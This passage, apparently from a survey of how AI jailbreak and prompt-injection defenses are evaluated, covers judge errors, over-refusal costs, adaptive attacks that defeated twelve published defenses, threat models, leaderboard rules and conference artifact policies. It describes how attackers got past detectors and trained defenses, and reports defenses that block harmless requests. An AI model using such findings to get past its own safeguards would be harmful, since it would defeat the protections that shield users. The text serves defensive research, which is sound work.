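A milder version of this can arise during training. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška et al., 2026) presents a defense that inserts punctuation marks into every prompt to disrupt jailbreaks. A program tried many insertion rules and kept those that led to low harm scores from a judge. The same judge then evaluated the finished defense, so the chosen rule may partly exploit the judge's errors.

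Reš and colleagues chose their judge carefully. Five people rated 1,104 responses from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared 15 candidate models with the average human rating. The best model was off by 1.42 points on average, compared with 2.11 for the human raters in their analysis. This is good evidence that the judge is accurate in general, but they used the ratings to select the judge, so the ratings don't show whether the finished defense had learned to exploit it.

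Maple and colleagues measured their judge's errors in both directions. Compared with human ratings, it passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. If $v$ is the true share of unsafe responses, a judge with these error rates should report a share of

$$
0.836\,v+0.379\,(1-v),
$$

which can't be lower than 37.9%, even if every response is safe. But the benchmark reports only 18.65% unsafe responses under attack and 11.08% without one. The judge must therefore have made far fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the human-rated responses, unless the published percentages mean something else. In either case, readers cannot use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

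Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise, though they consider the judge stable enough to rank systems. The human ratings are also limited because a single person rated all but the first 40 of the 859 responses. Nine people rated those 40 and mostly agreed on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88.

A paper should name the judge and its version, define a harmful answer, and report the judge's false positives and false negatives on answers from the defended model under attack. Publishing the judge's exact instructions makes the evaluation easier to repeat but also lets developers tune their models to the judge. Maple and colleagues withhold the instructions to prevent this.

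### Benign utility

A chatbot that refuses every request is immune to jailbreaks. A claim about a chatbot's safety therefore also needs a measure of how well it handles ordinary requests, as a counterpart to clean accuracy. This is harder to measure than accuracy on a fixed test set because people use language models for so many things.

Reš and colleagues report that their punctuation defense lowered the average quality of answers to harmless questions from 8.62 to 8.35 out of 10. That is a small loss, but the questions were short and not part of longer conversations. Extra punctuation might do more damage to a request that contains code, where a misplaced bracket can change the meaning.

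Yin and colleagues instead count how often their defense blocks harmless requests. It blocked 2.2% of the requests in a set of ordinary instructions and 1.6% in a set designed to test for excessive refusals. At a rate of 2.2%, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 22,000 of them. A defense can also lower the quality of every answer without blocking any requests, which this measure would miss. Average answer quality, in turn, can be excellent even when a defense refuses one group of users far too often.

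The usual measure of an agent's usefulness is the share of tasks it completes. Chang and colleagues tested several defenses on 40 prompt injections they had generated to fill gaps in an existing benchmark. Two of the defenses each let three attacks through, a success rate of 7.5%. The agent completed 90% of its users' tasks with one of these defenses but only 40% with the other. Reporting only attack success would have made the two defenses look equally good.

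These percentages are for tasks that the agent performed while under attack. A paper should also report the share of tasks completed without an attack, which is the counterpart of clean accuracy. An agent under attack may fail because the injection diverted it from the task or because the defense blocked a tool it needed, and only a test without attacks can isolate the second cause.

The usual tests can also miss refusals of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. A developer can train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, such as a request to play a role, whatever the request is about. Maple and colleagues point out that such a model could seem safer when it is under attack than when it is not. They advise reading safety scores together with a measure of what the model can do.

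### Twelve defenses and an informed attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did for language models roughly what Athalye and colleagues did for image classifiers in 2018. They noticed that designers mostly tested their defenses on fixed sets of old attack prompts. When designers did run an automated attack, it was usually a general-purpose one that was given little computing time and wasn't adapted to the defense.

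Nasr and colleagues examined twelve published defenses against attackers with three levels of access:

- complete knowledge of the model, including its weights and internal states;
- queries that return the model's scores for every possible next token or label;
- queries that return only the finished text or label.

At all three levels, the attacker could use a large amount of computation, because the researchers wanted to know whether each defense works at all, not how much computation it takes to defeat. They accept that a defense can be secure if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, but they don't consider a defense secure just because breaking it takes a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

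For each defense, they chose the type of attack they thought most likely to succeed and adapted it to that defense. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat some of the defenses. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automated judges are unreliable.

| Defense | How it works | What the attacker achieved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Unauthorized action | Above 95% |
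| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Unauthorized action | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective instruction | Harmful answer | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Harmful answer | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | A fixed phrase in place of the answer | All cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Unauthorized action | 96% |
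| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detectors | Successful injection | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Successful injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether a model can still repeat a secret word | A different task from the one requested | Over 80% accuracy on that task |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Unauthorized action | 95% |

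Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper reported 2% on a fixed set of injections. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching when they used the benchmark's standard attacks. The defenses and models were the same in both kinds of test, so the rates were low because the attacks were weak.

Ranking the defenses by this table would be a mistake, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure, so the tasks, underlying models and definitions of success differ. Making a model print a fixed phrase may be much easier than making it send money. The attacks also differ, because the researchers selected one for each defense. They state that they did not intend to compare the defenses. Even PIGuard's 71% is only a lower bound on the success rate a determined attacker could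 achieve.

To decide whether each result is a break, a reader has to compare the attacker's access with the original claim. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the detectors automatically, for example, the attacker could see the detector's confidence score. A designer who had claimed robustness only when this score is secret would have a weak objection, because participants in the competition also got past the detectors, some with very limited feedback.

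Knowing how a defense works can help an attacker considerably. The MELON defense relies on a hidden instruction in the agent's second run. An attacker who knew nothing about the defense succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one who knew the paper and the code. The 76% rate alone would refute a claim of robustness against attackers unaware of the defense.

On selected tasks and defenses, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while in every case at least one person in the competition succeeded. Nasr and colleagues therefore ask designers to attack their own defenses by hand before publication and to release them in a form others can easily try. The 2019 guidelines called for a script that runs the defense on one input. For language models, an equivalent might be a simple chat window.

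Many real attackers lack the time and computing power that Nasr and colleagues had, and the figures do not show how often someone with a single attempt would succeed. The team accepts that detectors can be useful against opportunistic attackers. A designer could honestly claim that a detector stops 99% of the prompts in a named collection of known attacks. The mistake, made in the original papers or by their readers, was to treat such a result as robustness against people who write new attacks.

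### Four recent threat models

More recent papers often describe their attackers clearly, but a clear description does not always make a claim that an outsider could refute.

Reš and colleagues describe three attackers for their punctuation defense. One is unaware of the defense, one knows that some defense is active but not which insertion rule it uses, and one knows the exact rule. They tested only the unaware attacker, using 22 types of jailbreak on 33 models. They explicitly do not claim robustness against an attacker who knows the rule. They call the attacker with partial knowledge realistic but did not test that case, and it isn't clear whether their claim covers it.

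Telling readers from the start which attackers a claim excludes is more honest than narrowing the claim after an attack. But under Kerckhoffs' principle, resistance to attackers who don't know about the defense is worth little, and the rule is a poor secret because it is the same for every prompt. The remaining claim is also hard to refute with a single jailbreak, because Reš and colleagues say that the defense reduces successful attacks without eliminating them. An outsider would have to show that the average harm score does not fall for the listed kinds of attack.

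*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the whole system, including the defense, and can adapt to it, but can write only in untrusted sources such as web pages and incoming email. The paper tests Progent, a program outside the model that checks each of the agent's actions against a list of permitted ones. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed against it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

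Under the 2019 guidelines, an adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one is probably weak, and Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have been. If the attacker uses whichever of the two attacks works better in each of their three simulated workplaces, the average success rate is 4.8%. Combining the attacks case by case could raise it further.

They also say how they would interpret the results of a strong, optimized attack. A success rate that stays near zero would be evidence that defenses of this type are better than the twelve that Nasr and colleagues defeated, while a rise like the one seen for those twelve would mean the field has repeated its mistake. This is nearly testable, but they don't define "near zero". Their own attack was neither strong nor optimized, so by their standard it is still an open question whether these defenses are better.

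Agents completed 45.2% of their tasks under attack without the Progent defense and 27.1% with it, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The study used one small model, and in one of the three workplaces no attack worked even without the defense. The study has not been peer reviewed, and the company behind it, LaunchSafe, builds its own products on the same principle.

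In its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, assumes an attacker who sends one text prompt, sees one response and knows nothing about the system's internals. Maple and colleagues excluded longer conversations, images, agents and retraining. They rewrote 264 harmful requests with known jailbreak techniques and sent both the original and rewritten versions to eight models with public weights. The benchmark's main result, the Resilience Gap, is the difference between the two versions' rates of unsafe responses, 18.65% and 11.08%.

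Averaging over techniques makes this attacker weaker than the description suggests. An attacker limited to one prompt would choose the most effective technique, and the most successful category in the benchmark produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, almost twice the average. The averaging also explains how three of the eight models could seem safer under attack than without one. A worst-case version of the gap could not be negative if the attacker may also send the original request, because the attacker would always do at least as well as that request.

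Outsiders would find it difficult to refute a model's score. A new jailbreak, however effective, does not contradict a result about a fixed set of old ones. An outsider would have to run the same prompts and get a different result, but MLCommons keeps the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. This protects the benchmark from the overfitting that Nasr and colleagues criticize. Authorized auditors can examine the full records, but everyone else has to trust the auditors.

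**The checklist.** Chang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, propose that designers list the kinds of prompt injection their defense covers. They describe each injection by nine properties with two possible values. For example, it may arrive in one piece or several, it may be visible to the user or hidden, and it may act at once or wait for a condition. Choosing two properties and a value for each gives

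$$
\binom{9}{2}\times 2^2=144
$$

combinations. Nine existing benchmarks together contain no example of 19 of these, or 13%. Among pairs made up only of the less common values, they miss 15 of 36.

Such gaps can hide weaknesses. None of 40 injections from an existing benchmark succeeded against one recent model, with or without a defense. Chang and colleagues then generated a variant of each with a combination of properties that the originals lacked, and seven of the 40 variants succeeded against the undefended model. The sample is small, but the model's perfect score clearly depended on which cases the benchmark contained.

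Under their checklist, designers should state what information the defense needs, where it intervenes, which categories they tested, and which they consider out of scope. Designers should also generate new test cases for categories that benchmarks neglect. If they follow the checklist, a successful injection in a category they claimed to cover would count against their claim, while one in an excluded category would not.

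People may still disagree about the category. In one example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the injection asks for a different bank transfer. Chang and colleagues treat these as separate topics, but a model they used for automatic labeling labeled them as the same topic. The checklist also has no item for the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts or benign utility, so designers need the older requirements as well.

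### What institutes ask for and laboratories disclose

Government bodies have begun to publish guidance too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from leading developers. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan for evaluating "misuse safeguards", the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. AISI argues in an accompanying post, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, that clear problem statements help a field make progress, which was also a reason for the 2019 rules on threat models.

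This definition covers jailbreaks but not most prompt injections, in which the user is the victim. A developer who follows the guidance would still need a separate threat model for an agent that reads email from other people.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case for safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to explain why the remaining risk is tolerable, because a robustness figure alone doesn't establish that. A 5% jailbreak success rate may be acceptable for mild insults but far too high for help with biological weapons.

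Developers have also become more open about the limits of their defenses. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". They also cite figures that Anthropic published for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. In tests, adaptive attacks on coding agents had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

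The number of attempts partly takes over the role of the budget. It is a limit that a developer can count and sometimes enforce, and success can only rise as it grows, so the results form a curve like the one for image perturbations. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the rate after $k$ attempts would be

$$
1-(1-p)^k .
$$

With $p$ at 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The first value is close to Anthropic's figure, but the second is much higher. Repeated attempts probably kept failing in the same situations because some were far harder to attack than others. Narisetty and colleagues write that the probability of failure "climbs toward certainty", but a rate of 63% doesn't support a claim that strong.

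A developer who reported only the first attempt could have claimed that the model resists 95% of injections. That figure would apply to an attacker who can send one email and never learns what happened, but the 63% figure is closer for one who can plant instructions on a hundred web pages or keep trying until one works.

Outsiders can check such figures only if the model stays the same. Rando and colleagues complain that companies often update their models without announcing it, so researchers can't tell which version they tested. Even public weights don't fully solve this when researchers rely on someone else's servers. Maple and colleagues selected ten models for their benchmark, but the hosting company changed its offering shortly afterwards, and two of the models never completed the tests.

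## What leaderboards and conferences require

Authors can ignore the 2019 guidelines without penalty unless leaderboards or publication venues enforce them. RobustML and RobustBench, two public collections of defenses, only accepted entries that met several of the same requirements. Conferences also have requirements, but these are mostly general ones about code and reproducibility.

### RobustML: a threat model written in code

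RobustML, which dates from 2018, consists of a software package and a website that collected robustness claims and outsiders' attempts to refute them. According to its documentation, *robustml*, the package is meant to make it easy to state "specific, testable claims", which Athalye and colleagues also asked for that year.

The package has three parts. A designer writes the defense as a program in a standard form and specifies the threat model under which they claim it is secure. An attacker writes a second program to attack that particular defense. An evaluation function then runs the attack against the defense.

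A threat model in code leaves less room for argument than one in prose. For the earlier example of 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the code would record the distance as ℓ∞ and the budget as 0.031. An altered image $x'$ of an original $x$ with true label $y$ then counts against the defense only if

$$
\max_j |x'_j-x_j|\le 0.031\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x')\neq y .
$$

A computer can check both conditions. If the attack changes even one value by 0.04, the image doesn't count, even if the model mislabels it. A check like this would have exposed the faulty attack that Fort examined.

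Some parts of a threat model are harder to put into code. No program can check what an attacker knew when designing an attack, or whether a person would find an altered image suspicious. Designers are also limited to the kinds of threat model that someone has already specified, though they can request new ones, according to the documentation.

RobustML's main weakness was that it depended on volunteers. Its organizers did not run a standard attack on each new defense, and according to Croce and colleagues, outsiders did not submit evaluations often enough. A defense with no successful attack listed might have been strong, or nobody might have tried to break it. By 2021, the catalogue no longer gave a comprehensive overview of the field, and it is unclear whether anyone still maintains it.

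### RobustBench: the same test for every model

Croce and colleagues instead chose the threat models for their leaderboard in advance, and they test each submitted model themselves with AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks described earlier. The attacker knows the whole model and succeeds by causing any wrong label. The budget is 8/255 under ℓ∞ or 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR images, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier research, where they were meant to be small enough not to change the true label.

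Fixed threat models make the entries comparable. They also avoid two faults that Croce and colleagues cite in the earlier benchmark DEEPSEC, which tested models under threat models they had not been trained for and allowed excessively large changes. But a designer who claims robustness to stickers, for example, has no suitable leaderboard to enter. In 2021, Croce and colleagues were considering leaderboards for stickers, ℓ0 and ℓ1 budgets, and changes not included in a model's training, if these threat models became widely accepted.

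Designers must describe the defense in a public paper and give the maintainers the trained model, but they don't have to release the model publicly. In 2021, the CIFAR-10 list for ℓ∞ had 63 entries, and anyone could download 39 of the models from the project's collection. Designers who haven't yet shared a model can run AutoAttack themselves and get a temporary entry. The maintainers mark it as unverified and may remove it if the designers never share the model.

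Each RobustBench entry lists clean and robust accuracy side by side and notes any extra training data. RobustBench enforces three of the 2019 requirements: a precise threat model, clean accuracy, and a known set of attacks. It only partly enforces a fourth, the release of the model, and doesn't require a curve of accuracy against budget.

A leaderboard also ranks only the models that designers submit, so it can leave out stronger results, such as those Wu and colleagues reported in 2025.

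### The three restrictions

AutoAttack relies mostly on gradients, so a defense can defeat it by making them useless. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude three kinds of model for which they don't trust a standard test.

**Useful gradients.** A model's output must generally respond to small changes in the input. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Both 0.42 and 0.421 become 0.4, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction. An attacker allowed to change each value by 0.031 can still raise 0.42 to 0.451, which the defense rounds to 0.5, but the gradient does not lead to this harmful change. An evaluator can use attacks that need no gradient, which are generally weaker, or replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation, as in the attacks on Sabre. The approximation has to suit the particular defense. Croce and colleagues knew of no defense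 that had achieved competitive robustness through zero gradients alone.

**The model must always give the same output for the same input.** Randomness makes the gradient noisy, which weakens attacks whether or not the attacker has access to the weights. Evaluators often average the gradient over many random draws, as Athalye and colleagues did against random resizing, but Tramèr and colleagues later found that averaging isn't always enough. Randomness also makes robust accuracy depend on how the evaluator counts images that fool the model only in some runs, so the result isn't comparable with the other entries.

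One requirement is that a defense not run a search before answering. Some defenses, such as Defense-GAN, solve an optimization problem for every input. To compute a gradient, the attacker has to work backward through every step of that search. If the search takes 200 steps, an attack of 1,000 steps has to work backward through 200,000 of them. Evaluators usually have to design a special attack for such defenses instead.

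The rules would admit only two of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses discussed earlier, adversarial training and its cascade variant. Thermometer encoding and image quilting leave the attacker without a useful gradient. Random resizing and stochastic activation pruning use randomness, and PixelDefend and Defense-GAN search for a replacement image. The rules would also exclude the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, because a RobustBench model must assign every input to a class rather than reject some.

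The two admitted defenses are also the two whose accuracy Athalye and colleagues could not reduce below the claimed level. This agreement is weaker evidence for the rules than it seems, because Croce and colleagues based them on patterns they had seen in broken defenses.

The restrictions also exclude methods that may work. Some mathematical proofs of robustness rely on random noise, and Croce and colleagues exempt such proofs from their general criticism of defenses that break the three rules. Designers may submit models built for provable robustness, but the leaderboard ranks them only by their accuracy under attack. A defense's absence from the list is therefore not evidence that it fails. Croce and colleagues accept that their rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will lift a restriction when someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

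### Outside attacks on ranked models

A model can meet the rules and resist AutoAttack without being robust. Three of AutoAttack's four components use the model's gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model. An attacker with the weights can do everything an attacker with queries can, so Square Attack should not find many errors that the gradient attacks missed. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading.

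The software therefore issues a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient attacks reached, which is more than 20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Croce and colleagues found a drop of over ten points for the k-winners-take-all defense. Its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, almost three times its accuracy under AutoAttack. In 2021 it was the only flagged model on the leaderboard.

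The warning detects only one kind of failure. Designers might also adapt their defenses to AutoAttack, deliberately or not, since everyone knows which attacks it contains. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks on any ranked model. A separate column gives each model's lowest accuracy under AutoAttack or any outside evaluation. Such an evaluation can move a model out of first place, as happened with MeanSparse.

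RobustBench still needs volunteers for adaptive attacks, as RobustML did. But unlike RobustML, it puts every verified entry through a reasonably strong test before any volunteer looks at it.

### Machine-learning conferences

Most defense papers never need a place on a leaderboard, but their authors usually want to publish at a conference. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to answer 16 checklist questions with yes, no or "N/A" and justify each answer in one or two sentences. According to the 2026 template, NeurIPS rejects papers without the checklist before review.

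Answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. The question about code asks whether the paper provides open access to its data and code, with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. Those instructions should contain the exact command to run, much like the one-line script in the 2019 guidelines. But reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code unless code is central to the contribution, as in the template's example of a new open-source benchmark. In the conference's separate track for evaluations and datasets, authors must submit all required materials by the paper deadline.

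NeurIPS requires ordinary papers to provide some reasonable way to reproduce or verify their results, such as detailed instructions, access to a hosted model, or the trained weights. For a defense, only releasing the weights lets any outsider run white-box attacks on the exact model in the paper.

In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to upload code and says it should ideally run without further additions. Reviewers don't have to read supplementary material, including the code.

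ICML gives authors a stronger incentive to submit code. In its 2026 instructions, it encourages them to do so and states that it will consider reproducibility and easy availability of code in its decisions. Authors may submit an anonymous online repository, but only on a branch that nobody modifies after the deadline, which helps keep the defense fixed at least during review. Reviewers decide whether to look at the code.

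For its 2027 conference, with papers due on 16 September 2026, ICLR encourages authors to submit code and strongly encourages, but doesn't require, a paragraph on reproducibility. It does require a statement on the use of AI. Reviewers don't have to examine supplementary material.

ICLR posts reviews publicly and lets any logged-in person comment under their own name during the discussion period, which runs from 29 October to 11 November 2026. A researcher who breaks a submitted defense in those two weeks can post the attack before acceptance decisions. Authors can revise their papers in the same period, so a commenter should state which version the attack defeated.

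### Security conferences

Security conferences often use the word "artifacts" for the code, data and other materials behind a paper. At many of them, a separate committee examines these materials in a process called artifact evaluation.

USENIX Security has the strictest rule among the conferences compared here. For 2026, authors had to make their artifacts available during review or explain in an "Open Science" appendix why they couldn't. USENIX says it will reject even conditionally accepted papers whose authors withhold artifacts without a satisfactory reason. The 2027 call for papers again requires the appendix at submission.

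The committee checks that everything the authors promised is publicly available and matches what they submitted with the paper. To be accepted, the artifacts must also stay public. The *Submission instructions* on secartifacts, a website about artifact evaluation at security conferences, require a permanent link from an archive such as Zenodo. A GitHub page or personal website isn't enough, because its owner can change or delete the files. A permanent archive would help in disputes like the one over Sabre, because outsiders could still download and attack the version that reviewers accepted.

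The website's *Ethics and open science policy* lists datasets, scripts, binaries and source code as examples of artifacts. The list omits trained weights but is open-ended, so a defense paper that withheld them would presumably have to explain why. Committee checks on whether the code works and reproduces the paper's results are optional.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which published AI-Guardian and Sabre, requires less. For 2026, it strongly encourages artifact submissions for accepted papers but doesn't require them. The evaluation starts after authors learn whether their papers are accepted, so a bad result can't affect that decision. The committee confirmed that the artifacts it lists as accepted are public, work, and reproduce the results claimed in the papers.

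A 2026 sample paper for ACM CCS, another large security conference, includes an "Open Science" appendix and refers authors to USENIX Security's ethics policy. It is unclear from the sample whether CCS requires authors to release artifacts for a paper to be accepted.

### What the rules cover

| Conference | Code | Trained weights | Threat model | Clean next to robust accuracy | Force of the rule |
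|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Yes | One of several ways to make results reproducible | No item | No item | Checklist is a condition of review; code is requested |
| ICML 2026 | Yes | Not named | None found | None found | Requested, and considered in decisions |
| ICLR 2027 | Yes | Not named | None found | None found | Requested |
| USENIX Security 2026 | Yes | Not named, but "artifacts" is a broad term | None found | None found | Availability is checked and a condition of acceptance, with justified exceptions; tests of the code are optional |
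| IEEE S&P 2026 | Yes | Not named | None found | None found | Requested after acceptance; checked if authors take part |
| ACM CCS 2026 | "Open Science" appendix in sample paper | Unclear | None found | None found | Unclear |

None of these conferences appears to require a defense paper to state a threat model or to report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy, though individual reviewers can still demand both. The comparison excludes IEEE SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, which may have its own rules.

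The conferences' rules on code overlap with the 2019 guidelines, but the overlap is not evidence that the conferences adopted the guidelines. The rules apply to every kind of research, so NeurIPS asks the same questions about a paper on translation as about one on adversarial examples.

A reviewer could use some of the general questions on the NeurIPS checklist to ask for the missing information. NeurIPS asks authors to state important assumptions alongside their claims, and a threat model is an assumption about the attacker. It also asks for all the test details needed to understand the results, which should include the attack's settings. But an author who has never heard of threat models would not learn from the checklist that a defense paper needs one.

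Suppose a paper reports 58% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured with a weak ten-step attack. Its authors release all their code, describe their computers, and give error bars of 0.3 points from five training runs. They can truthfully answer yes to every relevant question, and anyone who runs their code will also get 58%. If a stronger attack then reduces accuracy to zero, the original result was reproducible but gave little evidence of robustness.

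Error bars measure how much a result varies between training runs, so they don't reveal a weak attack. Such an attack misses adversarial examples in every run and overstates robust accuracy each time. A reproducibility badge has the same limitation, because it confirms only that the code produces the published number, which is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

The checklist has a similar gap for language models. It includes a question about whether authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse have described their safeguards, such as safety filters, but none about how well those filters withstand jailbreaks.

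### Box-ticking

Critics can object that authors will treat any checklist as a form to get through. The NeurIPS rules partly support this objection. A paper without a checklist will be rejected, but one with a careless checklist may not be, and the template tells authors that "yes" is generally preferable to "no". The template also says that reviewers will be asked to take the checklist into account, but the handbook only invites them to use it as a tool. Reviewers who don't open the code may not notice that a "yes" is wrong.

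Authors may answer "no" to questions on the NeurIPS checklist if they explain why, and NeurIPS instructs reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations. It publishes the completed checklist with each accepted paper, so readers can compare the answers with the code.

There is some evidence that artifact evaluation, which involves outside checks, has changed what researchers release. Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) write in the position paper *Living Artifacts Enabling Vertical Progress in Cybersecurity Research* that it has made artifacts more available and improved their quality, but has not yet increased reuse or led independent teams to build on each other's work. This is the judgment of two researchers who propose an alternative, and it concerns security research in general, so it doesn't show how the rules affected robustness claims.

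Better access to code would still help researchers test defenses. A rule like USENIX Security's could have saved Athalye and colleagues much of the work of re-implementing defenses in 2018. But it would not have stopped reviewers from accepting Sabre, whose code was already public.

RobustBench provides more direct evidence that outside testing catches errors. Croce and colleagues compared the robust accuracy published for CIFAR-10 defenses with their own AutoAttack results and found that several of the published figures were much too high. A checklist could not have revealed this, because the defenses' authors presumably believed their figures.

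Checklists suit some of the 2019 requirements better than others. If a conference required every defense paper to state its threat model and clean accuracy in the abstract, even a reviewer from another field could check that they were there. An author could still choose an unrealistic attacker, but readers would know which one. If a checklist asked whether they used a strong adaptive attack, authors could much more easily give a wrong answer in good faith, since designers often overrate their own attacks.

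Conferences can also reward researchers who check published results. Joelle Pineau launched a challenge in 2018 to reproduce published results, and it became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. Researchers whose papers are accepted will present them at the conference alongside the other tracks. This could encourage researchers to re-test published defenses, though a study that only reproduces the original numbers would not show whether a better attack exists.

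## How far authors follow the norms

None of the conferences compared above appears to require a threat model, so authors mostly decide for themselves how much of the 2019 guidelines to follow. Nobody seems to have counted how many defense papers meet all the requirements. Existing counts each cover only one or two requirements. They also come from different kinds of papers, so they don't show a trend over time.

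### Early counts

In the oldest count, from early 2018, complete source code was available for four of the nine ICLR defenses that Athalye and colleagues studied: Mądry's adversarial training, random resizing and padding, the input transformations by Guo and colleagues, and the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality. Some of the other designers may have released their code later. The study left out papers with mathematical proofs, so four in nine is not a release rate for the whole conference.

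Designers who released code were not noticeably more likely to be right. The new attacks defeated three of the four defenses with complete code, and wholly or partly defeated four of the five without it. Nine papers are too few to compare the two groups, but they show why counting code releases is a poor way to estimate how many claims are true.

Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that arXiv, a public archive of research papers, had one re-evaluation paper for every ten defense papers. They don't explain how they counted, so the estimate is best treated as a rough impression. One re-evaluation paper often tests about ten defenses, so at that ratio every defense could in principle be tested once. But the large studies described earlier took most of their defenses from leading conferences, so a defense published elsewhere may never get an outside test.

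### From 612,495 papers to 46

The largest collection of defenses was a by-product of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models can break published image defenses on their own. Carlini and colleagues needed many defenses with working code, so they filtered the papers on arXiv in several steps.

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Collect almost all papers uploaded over ten years | 612,495 |
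| Use a simple text classifier to find papers on adversarial machine learning | Just over 10,000 |
| Use GPT-4o, a language model, to find papers that might propose a defense | 1,652 |
| Drop papers with no link to code, then select clearly different defenses by hand | 211 |
| Try to run the code | 46 |

The 46 papers correspond to 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defenses and other researchers have re-implemented some of them.

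The 1,652 papers include many that don't propose a defense, because the team accepted a fairly high rate of false positives at that step to avoid missing real defenses. So 211 out of 1,652, or 13%, is not the share of defense papers with code.

The team also removed near-duplicates. Dozens of papers propose variants of adversarial training that change how the network learns but not how someone would attack it. An attack on one would probably work on the others, so the team kept only one or a few.

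The published numbers fit very different rates of code release. If half of the 1,652 papers, or 826, proposed defenses and 422 of these linked to code, the true release rate was 51%. But if half of the 422 were near-duplicates, removing them would leave 211, or 13% of the 1,652. If nearly all the papers proposed defenses and few were near-duplicates, the true rate would be close to 13%. The search also missed any code that a paper didn't link to.

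The last step is more informative about the quality of released code. The team got code running for only 46 of the 211 papers, or 22%, and most of the rest still failed after a few hours of work. Common causes were outdated software libraries and missing instructions for installing the code or training a new model. Some designers had probably released their code without the trained weights, since the team would not have needed training instructions otherwise.

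Following the 2019 guidelines on releasing code and models would have prevented many of these failures. But some of the papers are older than the guidelines, and even a perfect installation guide can stop working if, for example, a defense needs a 2016 version of a library that no longer installs on current computers.

The team stresses that a failure to run the code doesn't mean the paper is wrong. The code may have worked when the designers published it, and someone determined to break one defense might spend a week installing it. The 22% is closer to what a reviewer or a curious reader could expect after an afternoon's work.

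### Surveys of security papers

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defenses against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences (ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and NDSS) from 2019 to 2021. It found that 51% of them had publicly released source code.

The 51% covers attack papers as well as defense papers and corresponds to about 45 of the 88 papers. Only 24 papers considered defenses and the other 64 did not, so those 45 could include all of the defense papers or none of them.

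Apruzzese and colleagues report that most of the defense papers assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge, which is consistent with the 2019 guidelines, but they don't give an exact number. They also observe that defense papers address costs more than attack papers do, typically by measuring how much the defense lowers ordinary performance. This suggests that defense papers commonly report clean accuracy or a similar measure, though the survey doesn't count how many do.

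The survey also found that authors used the same words for different attackers. One paper's white-box attacker knew the network's architecture, weights and training data. Another's had no access to the training data, while a third paper called nearly the same attacker "gray-box". One black-box attacker had no data for building a substitute model, but another already had substitute models trained for the same task. The paper describing the second black-box attacker said in one sentence that the attacker had no access to the model and could query it. Most papers with query attacks described the model's output only as "a probability".

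All of these papers appeared after Athalye and colleagues advised authors to list what the attacker knows. An outsider trying to refute one of these claims could not always tell whether the attacker was allowed to use the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the "box" terms and stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each part of the system. For example, an attacker may know a network's weights but not how the system preprocesses images.

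Threat models were weaker in research that uses machine learning as a security tool. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) studied 30 papers from the same four conferences over the previous ten years. Most of the papers present systems for tasks such as detecting malware or network intrusions. Reviewers looked for ten common mistakes, including a failure to consider attacks on the learning component. They judged the threat model at least partly inappropriate for this reason in more than half of the papers.

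A shorter version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), reports that this problem was fully present in five papers (17%). In the other affected papers, the authors had dealt with part of it. It covers the same 30 papers as the longer version, so the lower figure doesn't mean that authors had improved.

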